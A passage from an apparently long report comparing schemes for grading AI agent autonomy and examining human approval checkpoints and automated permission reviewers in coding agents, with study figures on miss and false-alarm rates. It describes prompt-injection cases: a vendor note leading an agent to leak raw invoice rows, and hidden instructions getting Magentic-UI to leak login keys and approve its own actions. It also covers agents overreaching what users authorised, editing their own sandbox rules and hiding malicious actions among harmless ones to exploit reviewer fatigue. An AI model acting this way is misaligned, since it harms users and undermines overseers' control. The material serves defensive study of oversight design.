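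| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, each step down or to the right below the top row adds one to the score. A robot with a few simple movements therefore gets the same 3 as a chatbot with substantial influence over its readers. They present the matrix as a heuristic whose weights may need adjusting. They suggest measuring impact by "empowerment", which runs from 0 to 1 and captures how far an agent can influence what it will later perceive. This would underrate the chatbot if it never sees how readers respond, because its empowerment would be close to zero even if it changed many readers' minds.

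The matrix also has no obvious column for software that acts on other software. An agent that pays a bill through a bank's programming interface acts outside a simulation, but it needs no human intermediary and handles no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3 because it acts mainly through people but can also act more directly through such interfaces. That was a reasonable compromise for an early tool-using model, but current coding agents act mostly on other software.

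The top row has a similar problem, because an agent that observes and reports to someone can influence that person. The hospital agent should therefore probably get 2, the same as the persuasive writer. It would get 0 only if nobody used its output.

Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single, direct goal to generating one's own goals. Generality ranges from one specialised task to every cognitive task people can do. A list of an agent's tools doesn't show either property. A Waymo driverless car scores 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only 2 for generality, because it just drives. AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, scores 3 for autonomy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game.

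The extra dimensions are most useful for planning oversight. An evaluator can check a summarising agent by comparing its summaries with human ones, but an agent that balances many subgoals over a long period is much harder to check. A regulator can use an agent's generality to decide whether rules for one industry are enough.

### Degrees of agenticness

Other researchers use "agency" or "agenticness" for a broader quality that includes autonomy. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They decline to draw a line between agents and other systems, and instead list four characteristics that increase agency, especially in combination:

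- underspecification, how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it
- directness of impact, how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
- goal-directedness, how far it behaves as if it were designed to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning, how far its decisions depend on one another or look far ahead

Their example is a literature review. A user with a search engine types the queries, picks the relevant papers and writes up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic, then finds and compiles the papers itself.

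Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. This conflicts with Safin and Balta's terminology, because removing an approval step raises agency in Chan and colleagues' scheme but only autonomy in Safin and Balta's. Chan and colleagues don't treat autonomy alone as enough for agency, though. They describe factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots work strictly within the factory and affect only the intended product.

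Shavit and colleagues call a system more agentic when it can handle harder goals (goal complexity) and more complicated surroundings (environmental complexity), adjust to surprises (adaptability) and work with less supervision (independent execution). For example, an agent that plays any board game well handles more complex environments than one that plays only chess. Independent execution covers what a system can do reliably with little supervision, so a developer can't raise it just by turning off the approval prompts of an agent that keeps failing. Shavit and colleagues say agenticness is distinct from performance on a given task, but their components depend heavily on how capable the system is.

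*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) groups the terms used in several such schemes and treats independent execution and directness of impact as related. The two overlap but can differ. For example, a driverless car that often crashes has a very direct impact but poor independent execution.

Lassiter and Bent take their five dimensions from *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), which grades each as threshold, intermediate or advanced. The dimensions are autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, interaction with the environment, learning, and temporal coherence, which is consistency across memory, context and intent. Learning and temporal coherence matter for agents that keep memories, because such an agent may behave differently over time even if its tools and permissions stay the same.

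The definition of agency in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) depends least on tools. It covers how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. The paper proposes to measure and control agency with representation engineering, which works on a model's internal activity, so a developer could limit agency without removing any tools. An agent that can make payments but drops a goal as soon as anyone objects has high agency on Safin and Balta's ladder, but probably low agency under this definition.

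### TrustX risk tiers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* divides agency much more finely, scoring an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. Action authority, system reach, reversibility and data sensitivity each get a separate score, so the hospital agent and the payment agent no longer have to be ranked on a single scale. Other scores cover the ways data can leave, how many people a fault could affect, what the agent remembers and whether it controls other agents.

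A single 3 on any dimension puts an agent in Tier 3, the highest, as does level 5 autonomy on Feng's scale. The framework also averages the scores, supposedly to separate low risk from medium, but the average never affects the tier. Tier 1 requires a 1 on every dimension, and any average above 1 means that at least one dimension scored 2 or more. Apart from the adjustment for autonomy, an agent's tier is its highest score.

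This rule deals well with sensitive information. *TrustX* describes a sample decision-support system that only advises people and averages 1.42. Because it may handle regulated clinical or financial data, it goes into Tier 3, where controls include outside validation and continuous monitoring. The sample transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, averages 1.25 and goes into Tier 2. Safin and Balta's levels would reverse this order, placing the transaction agent at level 5 and the decision-support system at level 3 or below.

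Some of that disagreement comes from a questionable score. *TrustX* gives the transaction agent a 1 for action authority, which its rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions should get a 3, which would put both agents in Tier 3. The scores are only illustrative, but one judgement can change an agent's tier.

The framework's designers argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This rule is sensible for deciding how closely to govern an agent, but it makes the tier a poor measure of progress. Their sample tool-using agent scores 3 for both system reach and data exits. Lowering only one of those scores would make the agent safer but leave it in Tier 3. A designer should therefore work from the twelve scores rather than the tier.

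### One coding agent in every scheme

Suppose a coding agent works on a company's confidential software. It edits files and runs tests in one project folder, inside a sandbox with no network access. When the work is ready, the agent asks the developer for approval, and the harness then sends the changes to a shared repository, where colleagues can easily revert them.

The table shows roughly where this agent falls in the schemes that a designer could apply from its description. It also shows what changes if the developer removes the approval prompt, or instead keeps the prompt for the repository but opens the sandbox to let the agent's commands reach the internet and the rest of the machine.

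| Scheme | Placement | Approval prompt removed | Sandbox opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, user as approver | Moves towards level 5 | No change |
| Safin and Balta, agency | Level 4 | No change | Level 5, if it can delete files that have no backup |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 3, efficacy 3, goal complexity 4, generality 2 | Autonomy rises; efficacy may rise | Efficacy rises |
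| Chan and colleagues | High underspecification and goal-directedness; moderate planning and directness | Directness rises | Directness rises |
| Shavit and colleagues | Complex goals, fairly simple environment, good adaptability, moderate independence | Independent execution rises, if the agent stays reliable | Environmental complexity rises, if the agent stays reliable |
| Lassiter and Bent | Strong goal-directed behaviour, moderate autonomy, little learning between sessions | Autonomy rises | Environmental interaction rises |
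| *TrustX* | Tier 2 | Tier 2, if the developer can still intervene | Tier 3 |

Most of the schemes rate the agent as more independent once the approval prompt is removed, though they use different terms for the change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score may also rise, because the agent can now change the repository without a person's approval. Safin and Balta would object to a higher score, since the changes are as easy to revert as before.

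The three schemes differ more in how they treat the sandbox. Feng's scale deliberately excludes it. In Chan's scheme, opening the sandbox raises the same characteristic as removing the prompt, so someone who sees only the result can't tell which setting the developer changed. *TrustX* gives the sandbox more weight than the prompt, because opening it lets confidential code leave the company.

Safin and Balta's levels are the most direct guide to agency when choosing settings. Removing the repository would move this agent from level 4 to level 2 without requiring any other change to the system. The individual *TrustX* scores add the information risks that those levels miss, and Feng's levels cover the approvals. The user partly controls Chan's underspecification and can lower it by writing step-by-step instructions. Adaptability and goal complexity depend more on the model, although Kasirzadeh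 and Gabriel point out that memory and access to outside knowledge can raise goal complexity. These properties are more useful for deciding how much testing an agent needs.

All of the placements assume that the agent's limits hold. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* grades agents by what their design would let them do to their own coordination architecture, and treats permissions and behaviour as separate. It compares an agent to an employee whose account has full administrator access but who, by policy, does only routine work. If the coding agent's project folder contained the file that sets its sandbox rules, the agent could edit that file to open the sandbox. A designer who graded the agent by its current permissions would put it at level 4, even though that one edit would bring it to level 5.

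## Approval by a person at fixed points

The coding agent in the last example needed its developer's approval before the harness sent changes to the shared repository. That approval step is a checkpoint, which Safin and Balta define as a pause that always happens at a predetermined step, regardless of the quality of the agent's output or the agent's confidence. The person can approve the output, reject it and end the run, or correct it before the work continues.

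An agent that stops only when it is unsure will carry on when it is confidently wrong. A fixed checkpoint stops it then too, so a person has a chance to notice the mistake. However, the person also has to look at all the correct outputs.

Review is easier to audit when it happens at a fixed point. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes this benefit for a manual approval gate in the automated pipelines that test and release software. The pipeline records who approved each change, and no contributor can release a change alone. But work has to wait for a person, and pressure to ship can lead reviewers to approve changes without checking them properly. Only authorised developers should be able to remove or bypass the gate.

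Safin and Balta's two worked examples use human review differently. A tool that matches projects to funding programmes shows applicants a profile of their project and lets them correct it before the search starts, since one wrong field could spoil every match. In the mail-sorting example, the original design had an expert confirm each classification before the agent sent the email. The designers dropped that checkpoint as the classifier became more accurate, and now route only low-confidence items to an expert. This is reasonable when a mistake means a misdirected email, but experts can no longer catch mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence.

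### Plans, actions and finished work

A person can review an agent's plan, its individual actions or its finished work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it matters which of these the person reviews. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Partway through, hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

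| What the person reviews | What the review can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before work starts | A misunderstood goal, a poor method, the wrong auditor | Anything that goes wrong later, such as the hidden instructions |
| Each action, before it runs | A wrong recipient, amount or command | Harm that builds up over several steps, such as the raw rows in report.csv |
| The finished work | Wrong or missing results, and the combined effect of many steps | Harm already done, since the auditor now has the raw rows |

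Having a person approve each action fails here because nothing in the request looks wrong. The user allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval prompt helps people reject unsafe requests. They divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces, and each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Participants who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. That fell to 43% when the prompt showed the exact details of the tool call, and to 33% when it also showed the user's original restriction and a log of the earlier steps. The fourth interface presented the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice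 rows and was about to go to the auditor. Its users approved 24%.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the joined-up statement over the log is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The fuller interfaces also took more effort, with a median decision time of 33 seconds for the fourth interface and 16 for the conventional prompt. People using the fourth interface also approved fewer harmless requests, 86% compared with 92%.

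*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval mechanisms, found that most production prompts are closer to the conventional one, showing a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In its collection of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompts gave them too little information.

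Reviewing only the finished work can waste a lot of time. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of a 30-step task and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo 26 steps. A check after step 10 would reduce that to six. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time spent confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work. In the paper's study, 48 people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Tasks took about 14% less time with intermediate checks than with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks. The model optimises for time, not safety, so a designer would still need a separate check before any action that can't be undone.

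Developers often combine these kinds of review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They found that practitioners set limits in advance, follow some runs as they happen and review results afterwards. How closely they look depends on the risk, their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and how much time they have.

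### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, uses all three kinds of review. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs other agents that browse the web, write and run code, and handle files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

When a user's request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks a question. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes by message, or have the system write a new plan. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, the agent might plan to look on Amazon for a Surface laptop charger, but a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger can change that step before it runs.

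During the work, a component called the action guard checks each proposed action. Developers label every type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so it runs immediately. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model judges whether that particular click needs approval. Strictly, only the "always" label creates a checkpoint, because the model can let a "maybe" action run without approval. The user must also approve any new plan the Orchestrator needs partway through.

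At the end, the user gets an answer and any files, and can go through the agent's actions and screenshots or ask follow-up questions.

Twelve people tried the system for an hour, running three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza. Participants often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. They wanted to approve payments and other actions they saw as risky, but six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to the shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. Four wanted an option besides approving or refusing an action. Safin and Balta's definition includes such an option, which is to correct the agent.

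One participant reviewed the finished work by reading the code and every screenshot, while others looked quickly at the results. A final review can fail even when the reviewer notices the problem. Another participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted the answer anyway.

Accepting a plan also doesn't settle exactly what the agent will do. Mozannar and colleagues often found that an agent did more within a step than the step described. A more detailed plan would leave less room for this, but would take longer to check.

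Magentic-UI was also tested against 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None worked with the default settings. With the protections turned off, hidden instructions got the system to send out private login keys, and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. The self-approval attack shows why an approval button must be out of the agent's reach. The tests are weaker evidence about whether people would have refused the attacks. The system asked for approval before risky actions, but its sandbox and a browser without saved logins would have prevented a leak even if the user had said yes.

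### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a controlled study of how well people review individual actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

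Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It would have allowed only 6 that testers refused.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from approval fatigue, which Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't explain the whole result, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed from the start that the prompts didn't matter.

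This is strong evidence that people can fail badly at approving commands one by one, but 13.6% is not a general measure of human review. Anthropic ran the study and used it to support a change to its own product. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have had the opposite effect. The study tested only commands that were dangerous on their face, not errors that only the user could recognise, such as an edit to the wrong customer's file. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands.

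People did much better in a study with different prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94% of those the task required.

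Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved. Participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third should have been refused, so they had more reason to stay alert than someone watching for a single bad command. Approval rates also varied a lot by action. Only 7 of the 34 participants let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. The user had requested neither action, but many people would probably welcome the call.

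### Approval rates for actions and plans

Anthropic also reports that real users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users approve actions reflexively. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* takes an earlier approval rate for actions, 93%, as a sign that the human in the loop isn't working as designed.

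A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. Suppose that one command in 200 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands, while someone who refused 3% at random would approve 97% and catch only 3% of the dangerous ones. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, an experimenter has to know which commands were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its controlled study. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could likewise come from either more fatigue or better-behaved agents.

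The 39% figure has a similar problem. Users may reject plans more often because plans more often need changing. There are many reasonable ways to do a task, and rejecting a plan is an easy way to ask for a different one before the agent starts work. Users have much less reason to reject a command that follows from a plan they have already accepted.

Still, the figure suggests that many users read at least part of a plan, since it is hard to reject one for a good reason otherwise. Together with the controlled study, this makes it plausible that people pay more attention to an occasional plan than to a long series of commands. Researchers could test this directly by planting equally clear faults in a plan and a command, then comparing how often people catch each.

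Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of a lasting preference, because it may reflect only fatigue.

### A model of limited attention

If attention runs out, adding prompts could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with a guard, which is software that gives each action a risk score and sends the riskier ones to a person. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests they have already reviewed:

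r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the position of the request in the series, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is 100% reliable up to request C, then loses two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

In this invented example, an agent takes 100 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. The 20 actions the guard ranks as riskiest include 6 of the dangerous ones, its top 40 include 9, and its top 60 include all 10. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the requests, the formula gives the following results.

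| Requests sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average reliability | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 8.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 79% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

Going from 20 requests to 40 helps, because the reviewer sees three more dangerous actions and is still fairly alert. Beyond 60, every added request is harmless and only tires the reviewer. With all 100 requests, the reviewer catches fewer dangerous actions than with 20.

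Even when the reviewer tires, asking less often improves safety in this model only if the guard is better than chance at finding the dangerous actions. If the guard picked actions at random, the reviewer would catch an average of 3.8 dangerous actions when sent 40 and 5.6 when sent all 100. Each extra request would give the reviewer another chance to catch one, even at 20% reliability.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, labelled by hand and chosen to be difficult. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57% through. An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until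 there were about 100 harmless actions.

All of these results come from simulation. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and notes that the main result follows directly from that assumption. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also simulated approval policies under assumed fatigue, and found that the ranking of the policies changed with the assumptions.

Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands over time, as in the model, but even early on they caught only about 17%, which is below the model's minimum of 20%. If reviewers caught, as a rough guess, 17% in their first 50 requests and 5% after that, they would catch about 1.5 of the ten dangerous actions in the example above with 40 requests and 1.1 with 100. Fewer requests would still be slightly better, but more than eight dangerous actions would get through either way. For reviewers like these, making each review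 more effective matters much more than finding the ideal number of requests.

### Are approval gates a formality?

Some security specialists, including Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, think that approval by a person gives little protection. Brandwine argues that people are inconsistent reviewers, according to the technology news site The Next Web. He compares the problem to what happens in organisations when people take shortcuts, nothing terrible follows, and the shortcuts become normal. Approval prompts create the same conditions because almost every careless approval is harmless.

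A gate can also be a formality because the system doesn't enforce the reviewer's decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action, from an effective gate, where the decision controls what happens next. Even an attentive reviewer can't make an advisory review binding. A developer can check for this problem by rejecting a harmless action and seeing whether it still runs.

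One common response is to require approval at fewer, better-chosen points. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* acknowledges that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping, and recommends pausing only for high-risk decisions and giving reviewers enough context and a defined time to decide. Some products also let reviewers change an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can either confirm an action or take back control to change its details.

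The difficulty is knowing which actions are high-risk. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (0.52 on Fleiss' kappa). Turan's guard could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly every safe one. Those actions were deliberately hard to classify, and others are much easier. A payment or a change to a live database, for example, clearly deserves a pause. For ambiguous actions, a developer has to accept either more approval prompts or more missed dangers.

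Another reply is that checkpoints establish accountability even when they catch few errors, because a log shows who approved what. Pluralistic's *AI's "human in the loop" isn't* objects that the approver is an "accountability sink" who takes the blame without being able to prevent the harm. The objection is right about someone who has to approve hundreds of one-line commands a day, but it is much weaker for an official who receives a complete case file, has time to read it and can refuse to sign. The log looks the same in both cases, so an auditor should also check how long reviewers spent, what they saw and how often they refused.

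The case for checkpoints is strongest when a person carefully reviews a few high-stakes changes. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions when it changes important production systems, even though auto mode did far better than the testers. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval doesn't work but points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

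Adding the kind of approval that Anthropic's testers gave would barely reduce that gap. Auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. Anthropic's study didn't measure how well people review a single proposed database change when they are also shown its likely effects and a way to correct it. Hossain's results suggest that the extra information would help, but even with the best of the four interfaces, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

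## Automated reviewers and sub-agents

People review long series of commands badly, so some developers use an automated reviewer instead. Both this and delegating to a sub-agent make the system more autonomous, because a model does what a person would otherwise do.

How much autonomy an automated reviewer or sub-agent adds depends on what it replaces. Switching to auto mode in Claude Code gives the agent more autonomy if the user had been approving commands, but slightly less if the user had turned off permission checks, because the reviewer can block actions and, after enough blocks, involve the user again. A sub-agent adds little autonomy if the first agent would have done the same step on its own.

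Codex has a reviewer called Auto-review that runs separately from the main agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. An agent optimised to finish the user's task may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run. Developers can also test and improve a separate reviewer more easily.

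### How auto mode reaches a decision

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of the code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern and tries to delete them. Anthropic adapted this example from its internal incident log. Its *permission modes* documentation gives the current order of decisions, which is roughly as follows.

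1. **Rules.** Claude Code checks the user's standing rules, and a matching allow, ask or deny rule usually settles the matter. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code, since those commands would otherwise skip the reviewer.
2. **Routine actions.** Reading files and editing them in the working folder need no review, apart from certain protected files. Users can inspect these edits later through version control.
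3. **Fast stage.** Most other actions, including the command that deletes the branches, go to a classifier. It answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **Reasoning stage.** If the fast stage flags the action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. Here it should block the command, because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
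5. **Denial with a reason.** The agent learns why the classifier blocked the command, and gets an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. It might ask the user which branches to delete.
6. **Stop.** After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

At launch, Anthropic's auto mode ended the session at the last step if no user was there to ask. Current versions continue the session without the blocked action.

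The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and hostile text in a file or web page can't reach it directly. However, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked that number up or made it up. When Anthropic tried showing the classifier everything, the classifier did worse on overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user authorised. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

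### False alarms and misses

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases of overreach. The fast stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the reasoning stage added, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. The reasoning stage checks only the actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can clear those but can't catch dangerous ones that the fast stage let through.

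The table applies these rates to 10,000 reviewed actions, using two invented frequencies of dangerous actions, one in 200 and one in 1,000.

| Dangerous actions | Stages used | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Fast only | 846 | 46.7 | 3.3 |
| 50 | Both | 40 | 41.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | Fast only | 849 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | Both | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

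With 50 dangerous actions, the reasoning stage prevents about 800 false alarms but lets about five more dangerous actions run. The value of that trade depends on the harm those five could do. It is probably worthwhile if they delete files that have a backup, but not if one of them wipes a customer database, which would do much more harm than 800 retries.

When dangerous actions are rarer, a larger share of the blocks are mistakes. With both stages, about half of all blocks are correct if one action in 200 is dangerous, but only about one in six are correct if one action in 1,000 is. So a developer can't judge the reviewer by the share of its blocks that are correct without knowing how often the agent attempts something dangerous.

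At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, about a third of sessions with 100 reviewed actions would have at least one false alarm, which is why a denial doesn't end the session. False alarms alone would be expected to reach the limit of 20 denials after about 5,000 reviewed actions. They should almost never reach the limit of three in a row by chance, but they tend to cluster, because a classifier without information about a company's own servers will keep blocking the same kind of request.

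The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, about 9 of which were misses, so a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In the example with 50 dangerous actions, anywhere from 5 to 15 could run. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

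In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. It considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully.

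### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks the user for approval before doing anything outside the sandbox's limits. Auto-review sends most of these requests to a second agent instead, but leaves the limits unchanged. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In Safin and Balta's terms, Auto-review raises the agent's autonomy without raising its agency.

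The reviewer reads a shortened transcript that includes tool results and can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. When it refuses an action, it gives the main agent its reasons. Codex stops the current turn after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which may refuse it again.

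Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3.

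In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. At that rate, if 50 of the 10,000 actions had been dangerous and all 50 had reached the reviewer, it would have refused about 45. It refused only 7, so either dangerous requests were much rarer or the reviewer missed a much larger share of them than in the test. If all 7 refusals were correct and the test's miss rate applied, there were about 8 dangerous requests and the reviewer missed 1.

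It is also possible that few of the refusals stopped anything dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of an earlier sample of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven of 720 requests that users would have allowed, nearly as many as it refused in total. Some of those refusals could still be good decisions, since users approve some dangerous requests.

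### Why the two companies' figures can't be compared

The miss rates of 17% for Anthropic's classifier and 9.7% for OpenAI's reviewer don't show that OpenAI's is better, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions and OpenAI created its cases for testing. Anthropic's classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, a third of its miss rate on real overreach. OpenAI's scores also depend on the choice of cases. Its reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test also included categories such as destructive deletion and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed the added cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

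The false-alarm figures aren't equivalent either. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of harmless tool calls, while OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of requests to leave the sandbox, which are riskier on average. Dividing OpenAI's 7 refusals by all 10,000 actions gives 0.07%, but that mostly reflects how much of the work the agent can do inside the sandbox. A team could lower this figure by allowing more actions inside the sandbox, without improving the reviewer.

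Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to run Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review against the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of the difference seems to come from the agents' own models. Without a reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about 70% of the attacks that would have worked, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

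### Limits that the user never stated

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate, which they attribute to the different workload.

The later paper *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of this comes from missing information. The study tested the reviewers in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

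Yang and colleagues recorded 143 actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed. For 132 of them, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating whose files, which environment and which component the agent could change, and had the same reviewers judge the same actions again.

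| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

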